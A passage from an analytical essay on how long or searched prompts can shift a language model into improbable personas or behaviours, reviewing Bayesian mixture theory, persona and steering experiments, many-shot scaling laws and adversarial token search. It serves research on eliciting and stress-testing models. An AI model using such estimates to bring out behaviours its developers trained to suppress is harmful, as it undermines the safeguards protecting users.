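*(Own calculation, in nats. The third model picks the keeper afresh for one sentence in a million.)*

Five sentences are too few to distinguish the three models, and ten hardly distinguish the first two, so the test needs text well beyond the expected crossover. In the switching model, the total eventually rises by log[1/(1 − r)] per sentence, which is 0.105 nats here, so we can estimate r from the late slope.

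The bound holds for every text, not only on average, so one diary that exceeds it rules out a given α. With a real network, however, the total also keeps rising if the stand-in for Q is imperfect. One can therefore try several stand-ins trained on different diaries. If the total levels off for any of them, the test does not rule out the assumption for that stand-in.

The test also detects only models that respond too weakly to evidence. A model that counted every sentence from the keeper twice would reach even odds after three sentences, and its total would level off near 7.4 nats, which would be misread as a prior of about one in 1,700 (own calculation). Detecting this requires comparing the plateau with a separate estimate of α from sampling.

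Wolf and colleagues' decay experiment on Llama 2 partly tests this. The divergence from their stand-in to the chat model fell as the prompt grew, as it would for a mixture but not for a model that ignores the prompt. But a remaining excess of 0.1 nats per sentence, enough to reveal a switching probability of 10%, would be too small to see next to the starting values of 18 to 30 nats.

### Evidence from small transformers

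The Bayesian account is most accurate for networks trained on data designed to fit it. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies "Bayes-filtered transformers". For each training sequence, researchers draw a hidden task at random from a prior and use that task to generate the whole sequence. On such data, the predictor with the lowest average loss at every position weights the tasks by Bayes' rule. A transformer with unlimited data and capacity and perfect training would therefore satisfy the mixture assumption exactly.

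Trained networks only approximate the way the proof assumes a model weighs evidence. According to Baker and colleagues, they inherit the mixture form for long prefixes, provided the approximation error is well-behaved. The restriction to long prefixes matters because the length formula is most useful when it predicts a short prompt.

Baker and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of independent tokens, or sequences in which each token depended only on the one before. To check what prior a trained network had learned, they had it generate 5,000 unprompted sequences of 2,000 tokens each and compared the token statistics with the known prior. This comparison isn't possible for natural text, because nobody knows the true list of tasks or their weights.

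The training loss was standard for language models. Only the data was special, in that a single task generated each sequence from beginning to end. A network trained equally well on sequences that switch tasks would presumably learn to expect switches. It would still be Bayesian, but it would have no fixed component of the kind Theorem 1 needs. Evidence that transformers can learn Bayesian prediction therefore doesn't settle whether a particular language model has such components.

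Wurgaft and colleagues show that the components can also change during training. Besides the urns, they trained transformers on linear regression and classification, and the networks used either a list of the training tasks or the continuous distribution those tasks were drawn from. With intermediate numbers of training tasks, the networks at first behaved as if any task from the distribution were possible, then came to rely on the list as training continued.

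A formula that averages the two strategies, with three fitted parameters, predicted the networks' next-token probabilities almost perfectly throughout training. This strongly supports a Bayesian description of these networks, but it complicates the meaning of α, because two copies of a network trained on the same tasks for different lengths of time can give the same task very different weights.

The excess-loss test can distinguish these strategies. For a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, a predictor that initially treats every bias as equally likely has an average total excess of about 1.7 nats after 100 flips and 4.0 after 10,000. The total never levels off, but each tenfold increase in length adds only about 1.15 nats (own calculation). A rising total therefore rules out a fixed α, but not necessarily a short prompt. A logarithmic rise is compatible with a model that adapts well, whereas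 a linear rise means that the model keeps making the same error.

### Evidence from large language models

Results for large models are mixed. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether a model's predictions stay the same on average as it generates more data, as a Bayesian's must when the order of the data carries no information. For example, a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior that has seen three heads and one tail gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. It would move to 5/7 after another head and to 4/7 after a tail, which average 2/3 when weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a model also started at 2/3 but moved to 0.80 after a head and 0.55 after a tail, the average would be about 0.72, so its prediction would drift upwards on its own output without any new data (own calculation).

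Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property in three experiments. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data the way Bayesian learning predicts, and they concluded that in-context learning in the models they tested isn't Bayesian.

These experiments count against a strict reading of the mixture assumption, though somewhat indirectly. The property they test applies to data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin flips. The order of sentences in a diary does matter, and a mixture of diarists could fail the test on shuffled data points because its components model text as having a beginning and an end. Still, the experiments show that one can't take Bayesian updating for granted, even on simple data where the correct answer is known.

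A related check tests behaviours directly and needs only sampled outputs. The model writes many long continuations of several pages of the keeper's diary, and the tester counts how many are in his voice at the first sentence, the tenth and so on. If the components are fixed and differ in every sentence, this share stays the same on average. In the switching model with r = 0.1 and 2.3 nats per sentence, it falls from 89% at the first sentence to 34% at the tenth (own calculation). A falling share is a sign that the prompt has not fixed the behaviour, even if the first sentence looks right.

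Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave language models sequences of biased coin flips and compared the models' predictions with Bayes' rule. The models often started from poor priors, which accounted for most of the deviations, but their updates broadly followed the rule. Flips in the prompt also influenced the predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

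If this holds more widely, it is good news for the length formula, because a large error in α affects its result much less than an error in the rate of updating. But coin flips test a narrow range. A flip from a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads gives on average 0.08 nats of evidence against a fair coin, so overcoming a prior of one in a million would take about 168 flips (own calculation). Biased coins are also familiar, whereas the formula is usually needed for components that are rare in the training data. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because predictions can stay close to Bayes' rule on average and still fail a strict test of consistency.

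*Belief Dynamics* offers a different correction. It still assumes that evidence accumulates, but adds a discount exponent so that later examples count for less.

The persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, which Baker and colleagues cite alongside Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, is relevant to whether the components exist. A rarely played character is a natural candidate for Q, so the assumption is more plausible for a lighthouse keeper than for a habit such as giving over-long answers, which many characters could share. The persona selection model doesn't specify how quickly text shifts a language model from one character to another, or how likely a character is to last to the end of the text. A language model could select personas much as this account describes and still switch between them every few sentences.

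### Does a chat model's probability for user text mean anything?

In pretraining, every token of a document contributes to the loss, so the probability the model gives a text is a prediction of how likely that text is. In chat training, developers often show the model whole conversations but apply the loss only to the replies, as Meta did when fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2. Reinforcement learning also usually rewards only the replies. When only the replies are trained on, nothing keeps the model's probabilities for user text accurate.

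This undermines any calculation, such as the surprisal limit, that reads P(s) for a user's message straight from a chat model. If chat training has made the model assign a very low probability to all user text, an ordinary message may seem to have enough surprisal to overcome any prior. The excess-loss test has the same problem, so one should run it on the pretrained version or on replies alone.

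A model trained only on replies can still weight the components. It learns how likely each reply is after each kind of message. If the training conversations come from a mixture, the correct answer still follows the earlier formula for w(s), but Q(s) is now the frequency of message s in conversations where the keeper replies, and R(s) is its frequency in all the others. The formula no longer depends on how probable the message would be as a page of the keeper's own diary.

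The difference can be large. Suppose the user's message includes pages of a keeper's diary in 10,000 training conversations, and the Assistant answers in its usual voice in 9,990 of them and in the keeper's voice in the other 10. A model that has learned this correctly will reply in the keeper's voice one time in a thousand after such a message. Each diary sentence may carry 2.3 nats of evidence as a sample of the keeper's writing, but adding pages doesn't change the one-in-a-thousand rate as long as conversations with longer extracts show the same ratio (own calculation).

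If the training conversations contain hardly any diaries, the model relies on what it learned in pretraining, where a diary usually continues in the same voice, so the formula with the original Q and R may work well. Developers tend to train directly on behaviours they want to suppress, and for those behaviours each sentence in a user's message could give much less evidence than it would in ordinary text. For a harmless voice that nobody trained against, the evidence per sentence may have hardly changed.

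Wolf and colleagues avoided part of this problem in obtaining their values for Llama 2, because they compared how two models continued a prompt, not the probabilities the models gave the prompt itself. But using those values as β assumes that a sentence in the user's message carries as much evidence as one in the continuation. One can test this by sampling replies to messages of several lengths and checking whether the log-odds of the behaviour rise by about β for each added sentence.

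## Comparing predicted lengths with measured ones

Wolf and colleagues' fit for Llama 2 13B chat predicted a crossover at about three sentences. They compared this with the prompt length at which the model's replies changed, sorting the replies by hand and judging each only by its first sentence. After one sentence of the prompt, every reply was still in the model's usual manner. They describe the measured length as similar to the predicted one.

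This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three sentences come from watching the same model approach a stand-in as the same kind of prompt grows, without separate measurements of α and β. The fitted line and the sorted replies therefore describe one change in two ways. A stricter test would be to estimate α and β first and then predict the length for untried prompts.

The steepness of the change is a slightly more independent check. The probability of the behaviour should rise from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/β sentences, which is less than one sentence for the chat model and two to four for the pretrained model (own calculation). The pretrained model did change more smoothly, and some of its replies showed the behaviour after a single sentence. But both values of β come from the same doubtful straight-line fits.

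### Examples of a persona

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (posted November 2025, revised March 2026) contains a much larger comparison. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts filled with examples of how a certain persona answers questions about itself. Each question asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. The researchers ended each prompt with a new question and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

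The experiment used five personas that the model rarely adopts unprompted, such as one that believes life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the matching answer was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half. A model that just learned to answer "Yes" would therefore match the persona half the time. The prompts ranged over 25 lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, with 100 random sequences of examples at each length, and the probabilities were averaged.

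The averages followed an S-shaped curve, but not in the number of examples N itself. Two fixed components that give opposite answers should gain the same evidence from every example, so the log-odds should rise in a straight line. Bigelow and colleagues instead assume that evidence grows as a power of N:

log-odds of the persona = b + γ·N^(1−η)

Here b is the prior log-odds (negative for an improbable persona), γ is the evidence from the first example, and η is the discount exponent. (This exponent is α in the paper, renamed here to avoid a clash with the prior.) Each example counts fully when η = 0, as in the two-author arithmetic, but when η = 0.5, four examples give only twice the evidence of one.

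Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover:

N = (prior log-odds against the persona / evidence from the first example)^(1/(1−η))

If the prior is 10 nats against the behaviour and the first example gives 1 nat of evidence for it, the crossover comes after 10 examples at η = 0, 100 at η = 0.5 and 100,000 at η = 0.8 (own calculation). The length still depends only on the logarithm of the improbability, but it now grows as a power of that logarithm. At η = 0.5 it grows as the square, which is within the polynomial bound Wies and colleagues proved.

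The change is also more gradual at η = 0.5. In the same case, the probability rises from 10% to 90% between 8 and 12 examples at η = 0, and between 61 and 149 at η = 0.5 (own calculation).

A tester who ignores the exponent can badly underestimate the length needed. Suppose the log-odds are −10 with no examples and −8 with four. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 20 examples, but if η is 0.5, the crossover comes at 100. The tester could catch the error by measuring at 16 examples, where the log-odds would be −6 instead of the −2 on the straight line. The same measurement would give the exponent, because quadrupling the examples from 4 to 16 doubles the evidence from 2 to 4 nats, and 4^0.5 = 2 (own calculation).

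Bigelow and colleagues chart the fitted exponents and transition points but do not print their values. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all five personas reached their transition points within 128 examples, with narcissism the slowest. The 70-billion-parameter version began to match the personas after only a few examples. The difference could come from a weaker prior against the personas, more evidence per example or less discounting. Whatever the cause, a length measured on one model size does not carry over to another.

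Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose personas they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. Their sample therefore leaves out behaviours that need thousands of examples, so the 128-example range doesn't show how many examples improbable behaviours need in general.

### Moving the prior while the examples stay the same

Testing the role of the prior requires changing it and nothing else. Bigelow and colleagues used activation steering rather than retraining, which may also change how much evidence each example carries. For each persona, they recorded the model's activations on questions with answers that matched the persona and on questions with answers that didn't, and took the difference between the two averages. While the model ran, they added m times this difference to the activations at one layer.

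If the model represents the persona as a direction in its activations, steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains. The formula becomes

log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−η)

where a is the number of nats added per unit of steering strength. Steering therefore acts like a change of prior, and the examples keep the same γ and η. The crossover should then move by an amount that the formula fixes in advance:

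| Effect of steering | Crossover at η = 0 | Crossover at η = 0.5 | Crossover at η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats against the persona | 12 | 144 | 248,832 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 2 nats for the persona | 8 | 64 | 32,768 |
| 5 nats for the persona | 5 | 25 | 3,125 |

*(Own calculation, in examples, for a prior of 10 nats against the persona and 1 nat from the first example.)*

The formula uses four numbers, a, b, γ and η, to fit 725 averages for each persona, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. Bigelow and colleagues left out three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing averages. They repeated this for two other small models, a larger one and two other kinds of behaviour.

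| Test | Correlation with measured probabilities | Correlation with measured crossovers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five improbable personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| Concepts with higher priors | 0.87 | – |
| Swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

In the label test, the prompt contained sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped around. The model needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas. The formula still fitted well, even though there were three possible answers and no persona. This makes it less likely that the S-shaped curve is specific to yes-or-no questions about character.

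For concepts with higher priors, such as an interest in science or in music, the curves sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier, and the correlation was lower. Part of the drop may be statistical, because a probability that starts high has little room to rise, and correlations tend to be lower when the values vary less. If the prior log-odds are already positive, the probability starts above one half and there is no crossover to predict.

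Steering acts like a change of prior only within limits. For some personas the effect was regular up to a strength of 3 in either direction, and for others only up to 1.5. Much stronger steering pushed the probability towards 50%, even after many examples. In Phi-4-mini-instruct, another small model, steering had no clear effect. But within the regular range, the results are good evidence that the prior and the examples contribute separately to the log-odds. The length formula depends on this part of Bayes' rule more than any other.

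### How far this supports a predicted length

Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths, not longer prompts. For each strength they left out, the fit had already used the same 25 prompt lengths at other strengths, usually slightly weaker and slightly stronger ones. The correlations therefore show that the formula interpolates well between steering strengths, but not that someone who has tested 10 examples can predict a crossover at 1,000.

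A high correlation between predicted and measured lengths does not guarantee that the predictions are accurate. If every predicted length were twice the measured one, the correlation would still be 1. Someone choosing a prompt length would want to know the typical relative error, such as "within 20%" or "within a factor of three".

Fitting probabilities also leaves the prior poorly determined when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the model shows a behaviour once in 1,000 answers and the fitted curve gives one in a million. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.001, which has little effect on the fit compared with the large changes around the crossover. In log-odds they differ by 6.9 nats, or about seven examples at 1 nat per example and η = 0 (own calculation). It is therefore worth comparing the fitted b with the log-odds measured with no examples before using it as a prior.

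Averaging over sequences can also look like discounting. Suppose each example provides 2 nats of evidence in half of the sequences and 0.5 in the other half, with no discounting in either half and a prior of 10 nats against the persona. The average probability of the persona is then 25% after 5 examples, 50% after 10 and 75% after 20. When these averages are converted to log-odds, the first five examples appear to provide 8.9 nats and the next fifteen only 2.2 (own calculation). Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 random sequences, each ending with a random question, so some of the fitted η may reflect differences between sequences. Fitting individual sequences, or groups of similar ones, would help to separate these differences from discounting.

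Another reason for caution is that the exponent comes from matching an observed pattern rather than from Bayes' rule. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that a model's loss on the demonstrated answer falls roughly as a power of the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues start from such a power law, add up the losses over N examples and use the total to discount the evidence.

The resulting log-odds formula doesn't reproduce the power law it started from. A larger exponent shortens the predicted prompt under the power law but lengthens it under the formula. Suppose the loss is 10 nats on the first example and falls towards zero as a power of N. The demonstrated answer then reaches a probability of one half after about 625,000 examples with an exponent of 0.2, and after 28 with an exponent of 0.8. In the log-odds formula, with a prior of 10 nats and 1 nat from the first example, it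 reaches one half after 18 examples with an exponent of 0.2, and after 100,000 with 0.8 (own calculation). An exponent from a study of loss curves should therefore never be used in the log-odds formula without conversion.

A prediction from quantities measured beforehand would be more convincing than any fit. In *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) work towards this in theory by deriving a relationship between performance, prompt length and the KL divergence between the training distribution and that of the new task. Their analysis begins with a one-layer transformer and reduces sentences to key words, so it is still some way from describing a persona in a chat model.

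### When the components themselves grow alike

The exponent η also appears in appendix I of Wolf and colleagues, where it means something else. The appendix weakens the condition of β-distinguishability. After a prompt of n sentences, the KL divergence between the two components' next sentences need only exceed

β / n^η, with η at least 0 and below 1

The total evidence from n sentences is then at least β·n^(1−η), which still grows without limit, so a sufficient prompt exists for any prior, but it may be much longer.

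The same power appears in both formulas, but for different reasons. In the persona experiments, the two concepts call for opposite answers to every question, however many examples came before, so the components stay equally different. The model, however, makes less and less use of each example. In the appendix, the model uses all the evidence, but the components become more similar. After a hundred pages of the keeper's diary, the columnist has picked up the keeper's habits, so another page does little to distinguish them.

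When the components grow alike, behaviour can change quickly even if the weights change slowly. Suppose β is 1 nat, η is 0.8 and the divergence is no larger than the condition requires. By Pinsker's inequality, the two average behaviour scores then differ by at most 0.17 after 200 sentences and 0.04 after 10,000, on a scale from −1 to +1 (own calculation). By then the columnist is writing like the keeper, so it hardly matters which has more weight. A crossover length would therefore overstate how much text the writer needs. In the persona experiments, however, the answers cross over at the same point as the weights.

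The expression β·n^(1−η) can also be a very loose bound. It treats every sentence as if it carried only as much evidence as the last and weakest one. Adding up the actual terms gives much shorter lengths:

| η | Crossover from β·n^(1−η) | Crossover from adding up β/n^η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | about 200 |

*(Own calculation, in sentences, for a prior of 10 nats and β = 1 nat.)*

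The large gap at η = 0.8 comes mainly from the early sentences. Suppose the first sentence provides 1 nat of evidence. If the total grows as n^0.2, the second sentence adds only 0.15 nats, but if the evidence of each sentence falls as 1/n^0.8, it adds 0.57 nats (own calculation). The first version is right for the γ and η of Bigelow and colleagues, because they fit the total, while the second is right for an exponent measured from the evidence of successive sentences.

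To tell which kind of fading is occurring, one can measure the divergence between the stand-ins for the two components after prompts of increasing length. If the divergence stays high while the model's log-odds rise ever more slowly, the model is discounting the evidence. If it falls, and the ordinary stand-in also begins to show the behaviour, the components are becoming more alike. In Wolf and colleagues' comparison experiment on Llama 2, the divergence stayed large, so there was no sign that the components were converging over the short prompts they used.

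### Rival curves that fit almost as well

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares a formula based on Bayes' rule with three alternatives. The Bayesian formula uses a prior for the demonstrated task, the probability of a typical example under that task (P⁺), its probability under the other tasks (P⁻), and an efficiency coefficient K. Each example counts as K examples, so it contributes K·log(P⁺/P⁻) nats of evidence for that task.

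If the task has a prior of one in 1,000, and each example has a probability of 0.9 under the task and 0.1 otherwise, the crossover comes after 3.1 examples at K = 1 and 6.3 at K = 0.5 (own calculation). Halving K doubles the number of examples needed, but the evidence still grows in proportion to the number of examples. Arora and colleagues in effect assume that the discount exponent η is zero.

They first tested the formulas on small transformers trained on the artificial language of Xie and colleagues, with five equally common sources. The four formulas did almost equally well when fitted to all the data. They then fitted the formulas to only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, which is closer to what someone estimating a prompt length has to do. The errors are root-mean-square errors as a share of the average value.

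| Formula | Error when fitting the whole curve | Error when predicting the last 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic curve in log N | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |

The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five sources, which matches the training data. The efficiency coefficient tended to rise with example length, as expected if longer examples carry more evidence.

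For large language models, the results were less clear. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian formula at 0.163. Most differences weren't statistically significant. They conclude that Bayesian updating is compatible with how these models behave, but don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian.

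The choice of curve matters a lot for rare behaviours, even if it makes little difference within the measured range. In the logistic curve that Arora and colleagues used, the log-odds grow with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the prompt adds the same number of nats. The condition in Wolf and colleagues' appendix would give the same growth at η = 1, just outside the permitted range. The next table shows how many examples each kind of curve needs to reach a probability of one half from two starting points. The starting point is the prior log-odds in the first two rows, and the loss or log-odds with one example in the last two.

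| Curve | Starting 10 nats short | Starting 20 nats short |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grows as N, 1 nat per example | 10 | 20 |
| Evidence grows as the square root of N | 100 | 400 |
| Loss falls as one over the square root of N | 208 | 833 |
| Log-odds grow by 2 nats per unit of log N | 148 | 22,026 |

*(Own calculation. The last two curves have no floor and a ceiling of one.)*

In the last row, squaring the improbability squares the length, so the length grows as a power of the improbability rather than with its logarithm. To find out which row is right, we need experiments that vary the prior, because it stays fixed in curves for a single behaviour. The steering data of Bigelow and colleagues would be well suited to comparing all four formulas.

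Arora and colleagues also studied how further training changes the fitted numbers. When they fine-tuned their small transformers on text from one source, the prior shifted abruptly towards that source after a certain amount of training, and larger models needed more. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one text over another, changed the probabilities of the examples as well as the priors. The more of this training a model had, the worse all four formulas fitted, so an old length estimate can't be updated just by putting in a new α.

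The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had lower fitted priors than the base version for behaviours that its training discouraged. With enough examples, the weight of those behaviours still approached one. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of each task. This claim and Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that preference training raises β can both be true if training lowers P⁻, as in the example of the columnist whom an editor trained to avoid mentioning lamps.

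### Prompts of a few chosen tokens

All these lengths are for prompts made of natural examples. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues used automatic search to find much shorter prompts for Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token, and looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the most likely next token.

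For 5,000 passages, a prompt could make the word that actually came next the most likely one over 97% of the time. Prompts also succeeded at least 85% of the time with the 75 tokens that the model already considered most likely. In a third test, targets were drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens. With Falcon-7b, prompts made only 46% of these targets the most likely token, but for some of the least likely tokens, a prompt of four tokens or fewer was enough.

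A target's prior rank was a poor predictor of the prompt length it required. Among the targets the search reached, Bhargava and colleagues describe the required lengths as spread almost evenly, regardless of the target's rank. They conclude that a low prior likelihood doesn't guarantee that an output is out of reach. This is the most direct evidence against the expectation that rarer outputs need longer prompts.

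However, the comparison leaves out the targets that the search never reached, which were more than half of the total. Suppose common targets need anything from 2 to 10 tokens and rare targets anything from 2 to 30, with every length equally likely. A search that stopped at 10 tokens would reach all of the common targets and 31% of the rare ones, and the successful prompts in both groups would average six tokens (own calculation). Only the success rates would show the difference in difficulty. The actual success rate with Falcon-7b was 89% for the 75 most likely tokens and 46% for targets from the whole ranking, so prior probability helped predict whether the search would find a short prompt. A failed search doesn't prove that no short prompt exists, though.

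Rank is also a crude measure of probability, because two tokens far apart in the lower half of the ranking may have similar probabilities, while two tokens only a few places apart at the top can have very different ones. Plotting the required length against the negative logarithm of the target's probability, with failures marked as "more than ten", would test the logarithmic law more directly.

The four-token prompts are compatible with the surprisal limit, which constrains how improbable a prompt must be, not how many tokens it has. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so tokens drawn from it at random have an average surprisal of at least 11.1 nats, and four of them provide about 44 nats. Raising a token's probability from one in a billion to one half requires 20 nats, or two such tokens (own calculation). For a single token, the starting probability has to be an average over all the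 text that might come before the passage. Search can use strange sequences that no keeper would write, so its prompts can come much closer to the limit than a page of his diary.

The target in these experiments is also much smaller than a persona. The prompt only has to make one token more likely than each alternative, which can happen even when that token's probability is well below one half. A token that ranks first once needn't belong to any component that shows a lasting behaviour. The results therefore don't test the mixture assumption, but they do show that prompts found by search can be shorter than the length calculated from α and β for natural text.

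More recent tests with ordinary prompts show the opposite problem, where a model fails to produce a behaviour despite clear examples. *GenCtrl* (2026) measures how much of a requested range of outputs a model can produce with no examples or with five. The tasks include writing a string of a given number of characters, a sentence with a given average word length, or an even or odd number. With five examples, the best model on the string task, Gemma3-4B, covered 80% of the range from 1 to 10 characters. Examples can make it obvious that the user wants exactly seven characters, but if no component reliably counts to seven, putting all the weight on one component won't reliably produce them.

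## Checking the length against context windows and attention

The next step is to convert the predicted length into tokens and compare it with the model's context window. The conversion here assumes 20 tokens per sentence. Real rates vary with the language, the writer and the model's tokenizer, so for a particular text, counting the tokens directly is more accurate.

Developers state each model's window in its documentation. Wolf and colleagues made their measurements on Llama 2, which accepts 4,096 tokens. Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a study of how well models read whole novels, defines a "long-context" model as one with a claimed window of at least that size. Google offered a million tokens with Gemini 1.5 in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic followed with windows of that size in 2025.

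| Requirement | Sentences | Tokens | Share of 128,000 | Share of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nats, β = 5 | 7 | 140 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 30 nats, β = 1 | 34 | 680 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 10^100, β = 1 | 234 | 4,680 | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 30 nats, β = 20, after a system prompt of 500 sentences | 777 | 15,540 | 12% | 1.6% |
| 30 nats, β = 0.01 | 3,369 | 67,380 | 53% | 6.7% |
| 30 nats, β unknown | 6,000 | 120,000 | 94% | 12% |

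*(Own calculation, for a tolerance of 0.1. The last row uses the bound that holds without β.)*

All of these prompts fit in a window of 128,000 tokens, though the last one barely does. The system prompt, earlier messages, attached documents and usually the answer share the same window. In the fourth row, the prompt and the system prompt together take up about 25,500 tokens (own calculation).

The theorems do not include a context window limit. Wolf and colleagues allow a prompt to be any finite text, and mention in a footnote that prompts could be restricted to texts that fit the context window. With that restriction, Theorem 1 guarantees a suitable prompt only if the prompt length it gives is below the window's limit.

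### How little evidence is enough in a million tokens

The formula also gives the minimum evidence per sentence, β, needed for the prompt to fit in a given context window. With a prior of 30 nats and a tolerance of 0.1, the total requirement is 33.7 nats. A window of a million tokens holds 50,000 sentences, so β must be at least about 0.0007 nats. The minimum is 0.005 nats for a window of 128,000 tokens and about 0.16 nats for Llama 2's window (own calculation).

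If two authors differ by 0.0007 nats per sentence, their average behaviour scores differ by at most 0.04 on the scale from −1 to +1, by Pinsker's inequality. This is within the tolerance of 0.1, so the model would meet the target without any prompt (own calculation). The bound that holds without β is more useful. With that bound, a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to 0.005 nats per sentence, so 50,000 sentences can overcome a prior of 250 nats, or about one in 10^108 (own calculation).

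A prompt made of whatever pages a writer happens to have must provide more evidence than the best possible prompt. When two distributions are very similar, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is about twice its mean. Using this variance in the theorem for randomly drawn prompts, with a 90% chance of success, raises the necessary β from 0.0007 to 0.0016 nats (own calculation).

A million-token window is long enough to bring out a behaviour that shows in typical sentences, if the components stay fixed and every sentence counts in full. These conditions are hard to meet over 50,000 sentences. Even a small chance that the model switches authors between sentences would cancel evidence this weak.

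### Prompts that do not fit

Discounting can make the required prompt longer than the context window. With a prior of 10 nats against the behaviour, 1 nat from the first example and η = 0.8, the discounted formula gives a crossover at 100,000 examples. At 40 tokens each, that is four million tokens, four times the window of a million-token model. The same behaviour would need only 400 tokens at η = 0 and 4,000 at η = 0.5 (own calculation).

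The result is sensitive to the exponent. Lowering η from 0.8 to 0.75 moves the crossover from 100,000 examples to 10,000, or 400,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token window. The result is also sensitive to the evidence from the first example. If that example provides 2 nats instead of 1, the crossover at η = 0.8 falls to 3,125 examples, or 125,000 tokens (own calculation). Someone who knows η only to within 0.1 can't tell whether such a prompt fits in the window.

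The prompts in the published persona experiments are also too short to check the exponent at these lengths. The longest prompts in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* had 128 examples, or about 5,000 tokens at the same number of tokens per example. Predicting a crossover at 100,000 examples means extending the fitted curve to prompts nearly 800 times longer (own calculation).

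All these lengths assume that the exponent describes the running total of evidence. If η = 0.8 instead describes the evidence from each successive example, the crossover comes after only about 200 examples, or 8,000 tokens (own calculation).

### Advertised and usable length

A separate question is how much of its context window a model can use well. Researchers mostly study this by hiding a fact in a long document and asking the model about it. The original "needle in a haystack" test placed one sentence at various depths in unrelated text. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, added other kinds of needles and further artificial tasks.

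*One Thousand and One Pairs* lists three weaknesses of this approach. The evidence is only as long and complex as the needle, a sentence unrelated to its surroundings is easier to find, and results on artificial tasks are weak evidence of performance on real ones. Its own test uses pairs of nearly identical statements about a novel, written by people who had read the book.

NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes another aid by avoiding shared words between the question and the needle. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the document mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model must know that the opera house is in Dresden, because searching the document for "Dresden" finds nothing.

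*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa scores for two small open models, with and without a method that adjusts how the model encodes token positions based on the question.

| Correct answers on NoLiMa | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adjusted positions | 56.5% | 54.9% | 43.8% | 29.1% |
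| Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, adjusted positions | 38.0% | 33.2% | 20.9% | 8.3% |

Both models lose more than half their accuracy between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. They already do badly at 4,000 tokens, so length is only part of the difficulty. The adjustment helps at every length without adding information to the text, which suggests that the unmodified models fail to use facts the text already contains. Larger commercial models may do much better.

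The kind of question also matters. On a question-answering task in the same study, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% at 4,000 tokens to 71.4% at 64,000, and Qwen3-4B's from 85.2% to 69.8%. Usable length therefore depends on the task, and a length derived from one task can't simply replace the advertised window.

The study also tested LLMLingua-2, a method that shortens prompts by deleting tokens. At 4,000 tokens, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the question-answering task from 86.4% to 56.2%. Shortening a long diary this way to fit a small context window is likely to cause some loss, although deleting tokens may harm facts and style to different degrees.

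### Finding one fact and adding up many

These tests measure whether a model can find one fact, but the length formula depends on whether it adds up weak evidence from thousands of sentences. A model could do badly on the tests and still add up the evidence well, just as someone who has read a hundred pages of a diary may forget where the keeper bought his boots but still recognise his voice.

Newer variants come only slightly closer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version of NoLiMa with texts of 10,000 to a million characters, or up to about 250,000 tokens at four characters per token. The model must answer the question and cite the sentence that supports its answer. Some texts contain a second needle. In one variant, this needle contradicts common knowledge, so the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, but only in a single sentence.

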